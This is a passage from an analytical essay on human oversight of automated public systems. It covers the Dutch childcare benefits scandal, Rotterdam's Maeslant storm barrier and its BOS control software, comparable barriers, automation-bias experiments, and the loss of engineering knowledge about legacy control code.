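A parliamentary committee under Chris van Dam published its report on the affair, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), in December 2020. It blamed the tax administration, but also the ministers and members of parliament who had made a law with so little room for individual circumstances, and the judges who had upheld the harsh reading of it for years. The highest administrative court abandoned that reading only in October 2019. The government, which had estimated that about 26,000 parents were wronged, resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000.

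The tax administration did use software to choose whom to check. From 2013 a risk model scored applications, and officials examined those with high scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used Dutch citizenship as one of its indicators, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. The model helped to decide who came under suspicion, but it did not order anyone to repay €9,000 over a missing €500.

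Officials also came to suspect other parents without the model. A team investigated childminding agencies that it suspected of fraud, and stopped the allowances of whole groups of the agencies' clients without enough evidence against each family. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in one such case. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, advised in an internal memo that it had acted wrongly in the case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

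This is the best evidence for the third view. Officials and judges were involved at every stage and had the authority to reach a different result, but for years they applied a rule whose effects many of them could see. Putting a person back in charge does little good if the institution expects that person to apply rules as a program would.

Yet people also ended both scandals. Palmen's memo and the Australian lawyers' warnings did not stop the harm in time, but they later helped investigators show that the institutions had known about the problem. A risk model or debt calculator of that period could not have explained why its own rule was unlawful.

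### A flood barrier has no claimants

These cases are only a partial guide to the Maeslant barrier, because a decision about benefits concerns a particular person, whose illness, lost payslips or broken marriage may matter. Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, points out that automated decisions about refugee status or citizenship need legal protections that the ordering of search results does not. She also argues that European policy on human oversight relies on a harmful contrast between human and machine, and does not account for research showing that people supervise automatic systems poorly.

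When BOS closes the barrier, it makes one decision for everyone who lives behind it. Their personal circumstances don't affect how high the water will rise, so a rule that ignores those circumstances is much less likely to be unjust. The exceptions that matter are mostly physical, such as a ferry adrift between the gates, and someone on the bank may be able to see them.

A person who receives a false debt notice can appeal and, if they win, get the money back, though often not the house or marriage they lost because of the debt. Appeals also help an institution find its mistakes, if it is willing to learn from them. For example, a court corrected the Dutch rule on travel expenses for students. Nobody can appeal against a barrier closure while the gates are moving, and a ruling after a flood would come too late for residents. They have to argue about the closing level beforehand and rely on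 the duty team during the storm.

The facts BOS uses are also easier to check. If a mother paid a childminder in cash three years ago and the receipt is missing, her word may be the only evidence. BOS works with quantities that instruments measure, and within a day the measured sea level shows whether the forecast for the coast was roughly right, without anyone having to complain first.

For these reasons the third view suits the barrier better than it suits a benefits office. A computer can easily apply a rule such as "if the forecast exceeds 3 metres, close", and officials following it would have had little need for mercy or local knowledge. But even here officials differ from a machine, because they can depart from a rule for a good reason, as they did at the Eastern Scheldt barrier in 1998.

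### Keeping responsibility with people

Schmitz and Bryson accept much of the third view and use it to argue for automation, on certain conditions. They see AI in government as the next stage of what Weber described. A bureaucracy already contains procedures, files and chains of command, which increase what officials can do but carry no responsibility. They argue that AI should have the same role, and call it the "muscles, sinews, and ligaments" of an institution that people continue to direct.

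Their main fear is what they call an ethics sink, in which responsibility disappears because people wrongly treat a machine as a moral agent, something that can answer for what it does. They argue that institutions hold people responsible through rewards and penalties, which work because people reliably care about their freedom, income and standing. A developer can change what an AI system responds to, or delete its memory, so punishing it achieves no more than switching it off or repairing it would. They conclude that ethics sinks result from how people design institutions and software, and that people can avoid them.

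They set three conditions for using AI in a public body:

1. Clear and just lines of accountability lead to people for every decision that AI affects. Those people must have real freedom to act, so that they are not simply there to take the blame.
2. The people who use a system can check that it works correctly. They don't need to understand its inner workings, but they must be able to tell whether its results are right.
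3. The system does not damage either of the two purposes of a bureaucracy, which are to carry out the law faithfully and to keep the state stable over the long term. A system that applied every new law instantly might serve the first purpose and harm the second, if it removed the officials who would have questioned an extreme order.

Schmitz and Bryson's proposal is theoretical, and they do not test it on a working agency. Robodebt and the Dutch affair are fair tests of it, and they suggest that the fear of ethics sinks is too narrow. Neither scandal depended on anyone believing that a computer was morally responsible. Responsibility got lost among lawyers, managers, ministers and judges, as it did at Schiphol, and Davies's broader idea of an accountability sink describes this better.

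The second condition would have done more to prevent the harm. An Australian official with one claimant's payslips could have found a false debt in a few minutes without knowing anything about the software. The department had employed people to do that kind of checking but designed the new scheme to work without them.

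## Whether people can step in when the system is wrong

Correcting BOS is harder than checking a few payslips. Someone who thinks BOS has wrongly left the barrier open has to doubt a computer's forecast and then lower two 210-metre gates onto the bed of a shipping channel before high water.

The three views of automation predict different outcomes. If control stays with the people who write the rules, staff with enough warning and working equipment should be able to correct the machine. When they fail, the cause should be something they could have prepared for. If control passes to the machine, people should miss its errors even with the evidence in front of them, especially when the machine is usually right. If the institution already worked like a machine, it should matter little whether a computer or an official compares the forecast with the limit, because a bad forecast will mislead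 both.

### Pulling the plug at Rotterdam

Harold van Waveren of Rijkswaterstaat told EenVandaag in October 2026 that software was the biggest risk to the Dutch storm surge barriers, but that staff could simply pull the plug and close a barrier by hand. He acknowledged that two of the six barriers had turned out in 2025 not to meet the legal requirements. Since then, he said, Rijkswaterstaat had made technical improvements, added staff measures and started monitoring the barriers more closely.

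Switching off BOS leaves the gates in their docks and the channel open to the sea, whereas a circular saw is safe once it stops. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, distinguish arrangements in which a person can only let a machine continue or halt it from those in which the person contributes to the result. A person who only has to halt a machine needs to recognise an error, but correcting the result requires being about as good at the task as the machine. The team therefore only has to stop BOS if it is about to close the barrier for no reason, but has to do BOS's job if it is about to leave Rotterdam open to a flood.

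Closing "by hand" still involves a good deal of automation. People step in through a button panel, which Rijkswaterstaat describes as part of BESW, the system that runs the pumps, valves and dock doors. A team that ignores BOS therefore takes over the decision and the timing, but probably still relies on BESW to carry out its commands. People would find it very hard to keep a sinking gate level by working 35 pumps themselves.

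Van Waveren's reassurance is therefore strongest for a fault in BOS. If BESW breaks down, unplugging BOS does not help, and technicians have to move the machinery another way. Adviescollege ICT-toetsing notes that staff can operate both the Maeslant and Hartel barriers locally. The two Maeslant gates can also move separately, so a fault on one bank need not stop the gate on the other, although one gate closes only half the channel. The site also has a two-megawatt emergency generator in case the mains fail, according to H2O.

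If BOS had wrongly decided not to close during Storm Pia, the team would have had until about 17:50 to overrule it, nearly eight hours after the government's forecasters issued their figure for Rotterdam at 10:00. The sea at Hoek van Holland peaked at 22:20. The port needs two hours to stop shipping, and the standard procedure allows another two and a half hours for the gates to reach the bottom. In practice the team would have wanted to act sooner, since the water becomes dangerous before it peaks.

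A mechanical fault would have left much less time. Zijderveld and colleagues report that the gates began to sink half an hour after they left their docks and were on the bottom by about 21:30, only fifty minutes before the peak.

Deltares says the team has 15 to 20 people during a closure. Such staff may become harder to find. In its 2025 briefing on replacing BESW, Rijkswaterstaat warned that people with the right knowledge were hardly available to the agency or the companies it hires.

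Someone on site would presumably give the order to close the barrier by hand. In 2007 one of the three teams at the barrier was there to make decisions, and Don de Bake was "leader of the closing process" during Storm Pia. Rijkswaterstaat tasks the operational team with intervening manually if necessary, which suggests that the team does not have to wait for a minister.

Deltares says every team member must attend at least four training sessions each storm season, but does not say how many of them involve closing the barrier without BOS. For smaller flood defences, van Bree and Casteleijn require written procedures to cover calling out staff, operating the gates, dealing with technical failures and holding a yearly exercise.

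The staff probably get far more practice at making repairs than at overruling BOS. Adviescollege ICT-toetsing counted about 2,100 incidents at the two barriers over twelve years, roughly one every two days. It could trace none of them to the software that moves the Maeslant gates and runs the Hartel barrier, though the reviewers had only some of the log files and the finding does not cover BOS. Even so, the finding fits poorly with van Waveren's statement that software is the biggest risk, unless he meant problems that could arise as the software ages.

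A simulator could provide some of the missing experience. Bakker and colleagues built a prototype that replays past closures in three dimensions and shows how a failing pump would affect the gate. Potential users at Rijkswaterstaat liked it, but the technicians who do the work were more reserved. The prototype models forces, pumps and the reliability of closing, so people would learn more from it about a tilting gate than about a bad forecast.

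The team does not depend on BOS alone to learn that a storm is coming. Zijderveld and colleagues report that forecasters saw a storm surge coming more than a week before Pia, and told the barriers' managers in good time that closures were likely. If BOS had given no warning, the team would have had a reason to distrust it, and somebody should have asked why.

A forecast error of half a metre would be harder to catch, and one may have occurred in November 2007. According to Deltares, the barrier closed that month on a forecast of 2.60 metres, and the sea outside then rose much higher than expected, damaging dykes along the channel. The gates would have stayed open under the normal limit, but a lower one was in force that season. The lower limit happened to protect Rotterdam against an error that the team might not have noticed, though it is unclear whether the water there would have passed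 3 metres with the gates open.

Rijkswaterstaat tries to calculate how reliable its people are. Engineers developed a method called OPSCHEP for the Maeslant and Hartel barriers. *Comparison of Human Reliability Analysis Method* describes it as software for calculating the probability of human error. Waasdorp recommends making OPSCHEP a formal part of the fault tree, the diagram that combines all the ways a closure can fail, and checking human reliability in a structured way. Outside flood defence, McLeod (2016) writes in *Issues In Assuring Human Controls in Layers-of-Defences Strategies* that the process industries rely on human performance more widely than on any other safeguard, and that many organisations struggle to ensure it is robust.

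If nobody can close the barrier, people can still protect themselves. Maassluis, just inland, expects at least 12 hours' warning, and the high-water plan by van der Linden calls for police cars with loudspeakers to tell residents to leave. Some of the plan depends on local knowledge. When the water reaches 2.70 metres, the channel starts to flow into the drains of a business park unless a worker fits a board inside a particular manhole. According to the plan, weeds hide the manhole, and only one of its two covers is useful.

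### Barriers that people close

Staff at other barriers decide for themselves when to close them, and most of those barriers close much more often. At the Thames Barrier, which the Environment Agency runs, a duty controller decides, using forecasts of the tide, the surge and the river's flow. According to Dutch Water Sector, the agency closed the barrier for the 180th time during storm Eleanor in January 2018.

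| Barrier | Who decides | Closures | Closures in ten years of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thames | People | 180 between 1984 and January 2018 | about 53 |
| Hollandsche IJssel | People | 3 to 5 a year | 30 to 50 |
| Eastern Scheldt | People, with an automatic backup | 26 between 1986 and the end of 2017 | about 8 |
| Maeslant | BOS, with people as backup | expected once in 7 to 10 years | about 1 |

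The Thames figure includes many closures that kept the tide out to make room for high river flows. In the very wet winter of 2013–14, the agency closed the barrier 50 times. At the Maeslant barrier's expected rate of closure, getting that much practice would take 350 to 500 years.

This supports the view that skill depends on use, but how often a barrier closes depends mainly on the weather and the closing level. If a computer gave the orders in London, the staff would still watch about five closures a year and have a fair idea of what a normal one looked like. Rijkswaterstaat could give the Maeslant team more practice by lowering the closing level, at the port's expense, while leaving the decision to BOS.

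A controller's failure to close the Thames Barrier has never flooded London. That is a good record, but even 180 closures without a failure show only that the chance of failure is below about 1 in 60 per closure, at the 95 per cent confidence level. If a controller misjudged a forecast, colleagues would have several hours to correct the mistake, because the barrier normally closes soon after low tide and all its gates can shut in about an hour and a half.

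At the Eastern Scheldt barrier, people decide and an automatic system is the backup, the reverse of the arrangement at Rotterdam. When forecasters expect a water level of 2.75 metres, a team of ten decides whether to close the barrier, taking into account conditions in the basin behind it. If the team fails to act, an emergency system starts to close all the gates at once when instruments measure high water.

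During Pia, the team had to decide when to reopen the barrier. At 10:11 an automatic message warned them of a peak of 3.20 metres at about 21:50. Closing was straightforward, but Zijderveld and colleagues describe a long period when the team did not know whether they would have to keep the barrier shut through a second high water. The gates can open only when the sea is lower than the water inside, and the low tide after the storm was unusually high. In the end the sea fell just far enough for the gates to open.

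The peak came at 21:00, 50 minutes earlier and 7 centimetres higher than forecast in the message. People who relied only on that forecast and closed the barrier at the last moment would have been late. The emergency system is a useful backup because it doesn't use the forecast. If the team and the emergency system each failed once in 100 closures, independently of each other, both would fail together once in 10,000.

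Rotterdam cannot easily copy this. Each Eastern Scheldt gate takes about an hour to close, and the basin behind it is large enough to absorb some water in the meantime. If the Maeslant barrier waited for a measured level of 3 metres, ships would still be in the channel and the gates could take another two and a half hours to close. Its backup also has to act on a forecast, so it consists of people with access to a different forecast.

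### Venice on 8 December 2020

Venice's barrier, MOSE, consists of 78 hollow gates on the seabed at the three entrances to the lagoon. Operators pump air into the gates to raise them and hold back the sea. They first did this against a high tide on 3 October 2020, and it worked.

Two months later the city flooded while the gates lay on the seabed. The city's tide centre had forecast about 125 centimetres for 8 December. MOSE was still in a trial phase, and the rule was to raise it for a forecast of 130 centimetres or more, so the officials in charge left it down. The wind was stronger than expected, and the water reached 138 centimetres. It covered St Mark's Square and entered the basilica.

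People made this decision by comparing a forecast with a limit, as BOS does, and they reached the answer BOS would have reached. This is good evidence that an institution can behave like a machine without software in charge. Replacing BOS with officials who apply the same rule would protect Rotterdam from a programming error, but not from a forecast that is too low.

In principle, a person could have corrected the mistake, because the gates take only about half an hour to rise. But crews have to be in place first, and ships have to be told that the entrances are closing. According to press reports at the time, the procedure required 48 hours' notice. When the gauges showed that the forecast was wrong, nobody was ready to operate the gates that could have stopped the flood.

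The officials could also have departed from the rule earlier, when all they had was the forecast. Suppose that forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. A forecast of 125 then leaves a chance of

P(*Z* > (130 − 125)/10) = P(*Z* > 0.5) ≈ 31%

that the tide will exceed 130. Someone who saw that figure might well have raised the gates. The rule hid it by reducing the forecast to a single number below the limit. Afterwards the mayor, Luigi Brugnaro, called for changes to the way officials decided. The limit for normal operation was to be 110 centimetres, which would have covered this error with room to spare.

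The Maeslant team can look up the probability that the water will pass 3 metres. If they closed the barrier on a forecast of 2.90 metres because that probability was too high, they would be correcting the rule rather than a mistake by the computer. That is harder to justify, especially if the water then rises no higher than 2.90 metres.

### Braskereidfoss in August 2023

At a river dam, the dangerous failure is usually a gate that stays shut. In August 2023, the remains of Storm Hans brought extreme rain to southern Norway. At Braskereidfoss, a hydroelectric dam on the river Glomma, the floodgates did not open automatically as intended when the water rose. The river flowed over the dam and into the power station.

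Once the station had flooded, staff at the operator, Hafslund Eco, could no longer open the gates. The authorities evacuated people downstream and considered blowing a hole in the dam. The river then broke through beside the dam without any blasting.

The automatic system failed to act, and people had the authority to act in its place. Someone who reached the gates early enough, with electricity and a working control, could probably have opened them. A few hours later, that person would still have had the authority but could not have opened the gates, because the failure had destroyed the means of correcting it. The case supports the view that people can keep formal authority after losing the ability to use it, but also the reply that better preparation would have preserved both. A second power supply above flood level, or staff at the dam before the peak, might have been enough.

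Rotterdam has more protection against this sequence of events. BOS calls the team to the barrier long before the water is high, and people on both banks can see whether the gates have moved. But the city would lose that protection if a storm cut the roads before the team arrived, or if Rijkswaterstaat saved money by supervising the barrier remotely.

### What experiments show about people who watch machines

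Real failures are too rare to show how often people notice them, so psychologists create failures on purpose. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment in which people chose routes in a simulated driving task. There were five conditions, ranging from no help to an expert system that made every decision. Then the system broke down, and the participants had to choose for themselves. People who had been relying on full automation took longer to decide than people who had been working manually. They noticed the basic facts about as well as the others, but understood less well what those facts meant.

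This is a version of Bainbridge's argument about operators who lose touch with the process. It would worry a pilot more than it would a flood-barrier team, because a few seconds' delay hardly matters in a decision that takes all day.

Other experiments measured whether people noticed the failure. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. Participants whose system had constant reliability caught 33 per cent of its failures, while those whose system had varying reliability caught 82 per cent. When people had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the failures.

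BOS is very steady, so the low figure is worrying. But the Maeslant team has little to do during a storm except watch the closure, so its situation is more like the version of the task that people did well. That might change if a pump failed and everyone turned to look at it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or miss its errors because it is usually right. In a simulated flight, 80 students monitored the instruments either unaided or with a computer that alerted them to events. When the computer missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for unaided students. When it wrongly prompted them to act, about 65 per cent of responses followed the prompt, although the gauges showed it was wrong and the researchers had told the students the gauges were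 reliable.

Adding people may help less than one would expect. In a follow-up study, Skitka and Mosier found that two-person crews made about as many of these errors as people working alone. The 15 to 20 people at Rotterdam therefore provide fewer than 15 to 20 independent checks, particularly if each specialist assumes somebody else has compared the forecasts.

Professional experience only partly protects people from following a system's wrong advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions for 12 of the images were deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80 per cent of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it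 was wrong.

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered pictures, similar to X-rays of luggage, for tools. Searchers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. A failure by BOS to order a closure should be at least a hundred times rarer than that. Nobody has measured how often people miss something that happens once in 10,000 closures, and nobody could, for the same reason that nobody can test BOS that many times.

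The newest evidence concerns lost skill. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight suspicious areas on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

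| Examinations without AI | Number | With at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After the centres introduced AI | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

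However, the study was not randomised, so the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, and the doctors' workload may have differed too. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have kept the skill but paid less attention when the screen stopped prompting them. The result for patients is the same, but better habits might restore attention much faster than retraining could restore skill.

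Those doctors had once done the whole job without help, but hardly anyone has closed the Maeslant barrier in a storm without BOS. The Maeslant team therefore has to learn the skill in training, rather than keep one it already had.

These experiments probably understate how well people at Rotterdam would handle the decision to close the barrier. The Maeslant team has hours to decide, a separate government forecast and a city to protect, whereas most of the experiments gave people seconds or minutes, no second opinion and little to lose. The results apply more directly to the last hour and a half, when the gates are moving and people have to notice a problem on a screen.

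J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) let some participants experience failures of a diagnostic aid during training and only told others that it could fail. Those who had seen it fail checked its advice more thoroughly. A training session in which BOS wrongly forecasts only 2 metres during a dangerous storm would therefore be more useful than another in which everything works.

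### When people step in wrongly

People can also overrule the machine when it is right. In March 1979, after a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, emergency pumps started automatically to keep the reactor covered with water. The operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and cut the flow, and part of the core melted. If they had left the pumps alone, the plant would probably have had only a minor incident.

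People may also stop trusting a good system too quickly. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) found that people who had watched a computer model make forecasting errors became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a person. After a needless closure by BOS, the team might likewise be less willing to rely on it in the next storm.

Suppose that BOS fails to order a needed closure with probability *p*, and that the team then notices and closes the barrier in time with probability *d*. Let *f* be the probability that the team wrongly cancels a closure that BOS has correctly ordered. The chance that a wrong decision leaves the city open to the sea is

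*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Without a team it would be *p*. The power to overrule BOS therefore makes the city safer only if

*f* < *pd*/(1 − *p*) ≈ *pd*.

If BOS fails once in 10,000 closures and the team catches half of those failures, the team reduces errors overall only if it wrongly cancels fewer than one in 20,000 correct closures. If the team wrongly cancelled one in 1,000, the error rate the barrier's builders expected of people, there would be about ten times as many wrong decisions as with BOS alone.

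This is a strong argument against letting people freely overrule BOS, but it doesn't apply to repairs. Suppose machinery faults would stop two closures in 100 and the team can fix half of them in time. The team then prevents one failed closure in 100, a hundred times as many as BOS would cause at a rate of one in 10,000. The best reason to have people at the barrier may be that they can repair faults such as a stuck valve.

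People are sometimes very good at stepping in when an automatic system goes wrong. In July 2006 a short circuit outside the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden cut off part of its power supply, and two of the four emergency generators failed to take over automatically. Operators restored the supply from those two by hand about twenty minutes later. Cases like this get less attention than accidents because a successful repair often leaves nothing to investigate. Accident reports therefore make human intervention look less effective than a complete record would.

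The calculation also treats every decision to overrule the system alike, although a needless closure does far less harm than a missed one. Rijkswaterstaat could let the leader on duty order an extra closure alone, but require a second person, working from a separate forecast, to agree before anyone cancels a closure.

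## Whether people still understand the system

A member of the duty team who wants to overrule BOS needs to know roughly what it should have decided. That is not hard to learn, because the closing rule consists of two water levels. An engineer replacing part of the control system needs to know much more, such as what the pumps should do if a sensor stops reporting while a dock is filling. Anyone who wants to change the rules also needs to know why the designers chose them, because a step that looks pointless may prevent an accident.

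People can lose one of these kinds of knowledge and keep the others. Most of the evidence of loss comes from Rijkswaterstaat's attempts to maintain and replace the barrier's control systems, so it concerns the engineers more than the duty team.

### What only the supplier knew

Computable reported that Rijkswaterstaat signed a €1.5 million contract in 2009 with Logica, the successor to the firm that wrote BOS, to maintain the system. Logica won the 2011 contract without competition because of its knowledge, and that contract runs until 2028.

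Something similar happened that year with BESL, which moves the Maeslant gates, and BESH, which runs the Hartel barrier. Rijkswaterstaat replaced their hardware, modernised parts of their software and gave the work directly to the existing suppliers. According to Adviescollege ICT-toetsing (AcICT), the agency decided that next time it would invite bids from across Europe. But fourteen years after the Maeslant barrier opened, the documentation was already too poor for a new supplier to work from, so engineers would first have to reconstruct what the two systems did.

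A supplier in this position is hard to replace. Suppose a job would cost a firm that knows the system €1 million, and a newcomer would have to spend another €500,000 learning it. The existing supplier can charge almost €1.5 million and still win. Rijkswaterstaat could reduce that advantage by paying for better documents now, but it would benefit only when the next contract came up. Each contract that goes to the same firm also adds to what only that firm knows.

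An operator can depend on a supplier for knowledge of a system that people still understand. In 2011 people at Logica understood BOS, and Rijkswaterstaat could telephone them. But Rijkswaterstaat's control over the barrier then depended partly on whether Logica stayed in business, kept those people and remained willing to help.

### A specification that few engineers can read

Engineers specified BOS in the mathematical notations Z and Promela to leave no room for misunderstanding. About thirty years later, Goorden and colleagues reported that Rijkswaterstaat's industrial partners no longer knew enough about either notation to understand the specifications fully, and doubted that an existing software company could use them to renovate BOS or build its successor.

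The researchers were proposing a new method, so they had some reason to stress the weaknesses of the old one. But two of them worked at Rijkswaterstaat, which also supported the project and had little to gain by exaggerating how poorly people understand its own barrier.

The problem with the notations is fairly easy to solve. Z is based on set theory and logic, which many computer scientists study, and manuals for both notations still exist. AI models can now also explain such formulas in ordinary language, so the shortage of people who can read them is less serious than it was in 2022. However, manuals and AI models can't recover reasons that nobody wrote down.

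Many of the reasons behind BOS's operating rules are missing. Before blocking the channel, for example, BOS sends a message to the port, raises the water in the dock and opens the dock doors. These three steps could be ordered in six ways. The text gives only one, and it takes an expert to say whether the other five would be dangerous or just unusual. Goorden and colleagues add that people who modelled the system in the past usually did not record why they made their choices.

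Goorden and colleagues thank Piotr Klimczak of Rijkswaterstaat for many in-depth discussions about BOS and the barrier, so in 2022 the agency still had at least one person who could help explain why BOS worked as it did. They also write that BOS was still working as intended.

Knowledge that only a few people hold is easy to lose. If a team of 20 loses a tenth of its members every year, the number of original members left after 28 years, roughly the time BOS has been in full operation, is

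20 × 0.9<sup>28</sup> ≈ 1.

New members can learn from those about to leave if they overlap. But people often pass on this kind of knowledge while dealing with a problem together, and they have few chances to do so at a barrier that rarely closes in a storm.

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that all software depended on such knowledge. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that programmers develop a theory of their program as they write it. This theory lets them explain how each part relates to the world, why it is the way it is, and how to change it when people need something new. In one of his examples, a second team set out to extend a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer. The team had the full documentation, the annotated code and advice from the original team, but still proposed additions that ignored what the compiler's structure already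 made possible. The original team saw the problem immediately.

Naur called a program dead once the team that held its theory had broken up, even if computers still ran it. By that definition, BOS was still alive in 2022. Naur also thought nobody could rebuild a program's theory from documents alone. The work on BOS doesn't refute this second claim, because the researchers had experts who could correct their mistakes.

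### Ninety-two open questions

When AcICT reviewed the planned replacement of BESL and BESH in 2023, engineers had already tried to reconstruct what the two systems did. They still had 77 questions about BESL and 15 about BESH that they could not answer from the 2011 documents. To settle them, they needed the code that was actually running.

Rijkswaterstaat intended to give that code to the winning bidder, but after more than a year it was still unclear which parts of the BESL code the agency was allowed to share. AcICT advised the agency to formally ask the supplier for full ownership of the code or the right to use it. AcICT's summary of the project gives no figure for the software's size. The reviewers received only a small part of the log files, and they considered this a risk in itself.

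AcICT also found three different "realities": the running software, the reconstruction of it, and a new environment for automatic testing that engineers had not based on the reconstruction. It warned that new software might behave differently from the old without the tests revealing it. Suppose the old software waits ten seconds after stopping a motor, because an engineer once found that reversing it sooner damaged the gears. If the reconstruction leaves out the wait and the test environment doesn't check for it, new software could pass every test and then damage the gears at the barrier.

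However, the old software had worked so well that AcICT advised Rijkswaterstaat to keep it, unless further analysis showed that it was unreliable. The agency agreed and stopped the tender. *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2023), a letter to parliament, explains that stopping the tender would give the agency time to write better requirements and remove the differences between the design, the software and the tests. An internal note (Rijkswaterstaat, 2023) adds that the agency would repay the bidders' costs.

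AcICT counted 2,100 incidents and found no software faults among them, which is good evidence that the software causes little everyday trouble. If software had caused more than about 1 in 700 incidents, AcICT would probably have found at least one such case, provided that people had recorded and classified the incidents correctly.

It is weaker evidence about what would happen in a storm. Over twelve years, one barrier goes through about 144 monthly tests and 12 annual closures. Even if all 156 had used all the software and succeeded, they would only rule out a failure probability above about 1 in 50, at the 95 per cent confidence level. AcICT assumed that people had found and fixed any remaining errors during 25 years of use. That is reasonable for commands the barrier uses every month, but less so for code that runs only after an unusual fault. AcICT itself wanted Rijkswaterstaat to build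 a simulator that could reproduce exceptional error messages.

Software can therefore be reliable even if its owner cannot fully explain it. AcICT still told Rijkswaterstaat to answer all the open questions, but the agency has less reason to hurry while its software works. The review covered only BESL and BESH, so we can't conclude much about BOS or BESW from the 92 questions or the good record.

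### Replacing BESW by 2030

BESW runs the pumps, valves and dock doors, and Rijkswaterstaat has found it very hard to replace. The agency restarted an earlier control-system replacement after a review in 2018. In its October 2025 briefing for companies, it said it still had no new BESW, despite trying several conventional contract types. It had also been unable to write a complete specification that divided the risk fairly without companies' help.

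The agency gave the scarcity of knowledge as one reason. The Maeslant barrier has a different purpose from most of the agency's other structures, operates much less often, and requires a different approach to calculating and demonstrating the chance of failure. So an engineer who has automated ten ordinary locks will have relevant experience, but not all the knowledge needed for this job.

Delaying replacement is risky because the present system will reach the end of its technical life in 2030. Rijkswaterstaat's *Marktconsultatie inzake project Vervangen Bediening- en Besturingssysteem Maeslantkering* (2025) warns that it will then no longer meet the reliability requirements. Engineers cannot just install a newer version of the same equipment, because it has no direct successor. In October 2025 BESW also did not meet the legal requirements for machine safety and cybersecurity.

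Rijkswaterstaat also finds BESW so hard to maintain that improvements don't get made. BESW does not block anyone's orders, and staff can operate the barrier without BOS. But this is still a loss of control, because people who want to improve the system and have the authority to do so are leaving it as it is. Even the replacement will include only minor changes to what the system does, and Rijkswaterstaat has put off larger ones until after 2030.

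At a meeting with fourteen companies in November 2025, Rijkswaterstaat described the existing design documents as partly incomplete or contradictory, and asked bidders how they would deal with that. According to Rijkswaterstaat's *Terugkoppeling Schriftelijke Marktconsultatie II project BESW* (2026), companies responded that they wanted complete, up-to-date documents and access to the existing code, and warned that gaps in the documentation could cause delays. They also asked the agency to keep its own team stable and make experts available.

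Before choosing a supplier, Rijkswaterstaat wants up to three companies to spend six months building a small part of the system as a trial. It first considered the dock controls, but decided that even these were too much for the time available. Companies estimated that the trial would take each company three to ten full-time staff for about half a year. For three companies, that comes to between 4.5 and 15 person-years before anyone starts on the full system. Writing all of BOS took about 25 person-years. The comparison is rough, because BOS and BESW do different work, but it gives an idea of how much work it can take to bring new companies into such a project.

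Some knowledge may not reach the people who need it. At the November meeting, a company mentioned Delft University of Technology's digital twin of the barrier, a computer model that imitates its behaviour. Rijkswaterstaat's representatives had not heard of it. If this was the simulator that Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman described in 2024, others at the agency had already tried it.

Rijkswaterstaat moved the start of the tender from February to September 2026, partly to use the results of a new AcICT review of the BESW project. 1848.nl's *Resultaten Onderzoek Adviescollege ICT-toetsing naar vervanging BESW* (2026) shows that the minister sent AcICT's report to parliament on 18 September. At the end of 2025 Rijkswaterstaat still considered delivery in 2030 feasible. Companies thought the work could go faster if the agency used proven techniques, tested earlier and carried over existing parts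 instead of rebuilding everything. The last suggestion resembles AcICT's earlier recommendation for BESL and BESH.

The "moderate" rating for the storm surge barriers came a month later. Harold van Waveren told EenVandaag that outdated software was one cause of the maintenance backlog and that the software at the Maeslant barrier was due for replacement. He also mentioned power supplies, machinery and electrical equipment that could reach the end of their lives. The rating therefore reflects the overall condition of the barriers, not how well people understand them.

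### Writing the reasons down

The mathematical model that Goorden and colleagues built of part of BOS was a trial of a method called supervisor synthesis. In ordinary programming, an engineer writes the steps that a controller should follow. With this method, engineers describe the equipment and the conditions it has to meet, and a computer works out a controller. It works as follows:

1. Engineers describe everything the equipment could do if nothing restrained it. In the model of a dock, for example, BOS can order the water to rise, the control system can report that it has started, and later it can report that the gate is floating.
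2. They separate the events that the controller can prevent from those it can't. BOS can hold back an order to open the doors, but it cannot prevent the report that the gate is floating.
3. They write each requirement as a condition, such as "opening the dock doors needs the gate to be floating".
4. The computer rules out every situation that breaks a requirement. It also rules out situations from which an event beyond the controller's influence could lead to a forbidden one, and situations from which the system could never complete its task. It repeats this until there is nothing left to rule out.

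The resulting controller forbids only what it has to. In the trial, it has eight million situations and allows about 40 million steps between them, an average of five from each. People could never check all these steps by hand.

The third step helps most with lost knowledge. Someone who writes "first the message, then the water, then the doors" can copy the order from an old document without knowing the reason for it. But to write a condition, the engineer has to decide what each step depends on. This is how experts spotted the researchers' mistake about the port's confirmation.

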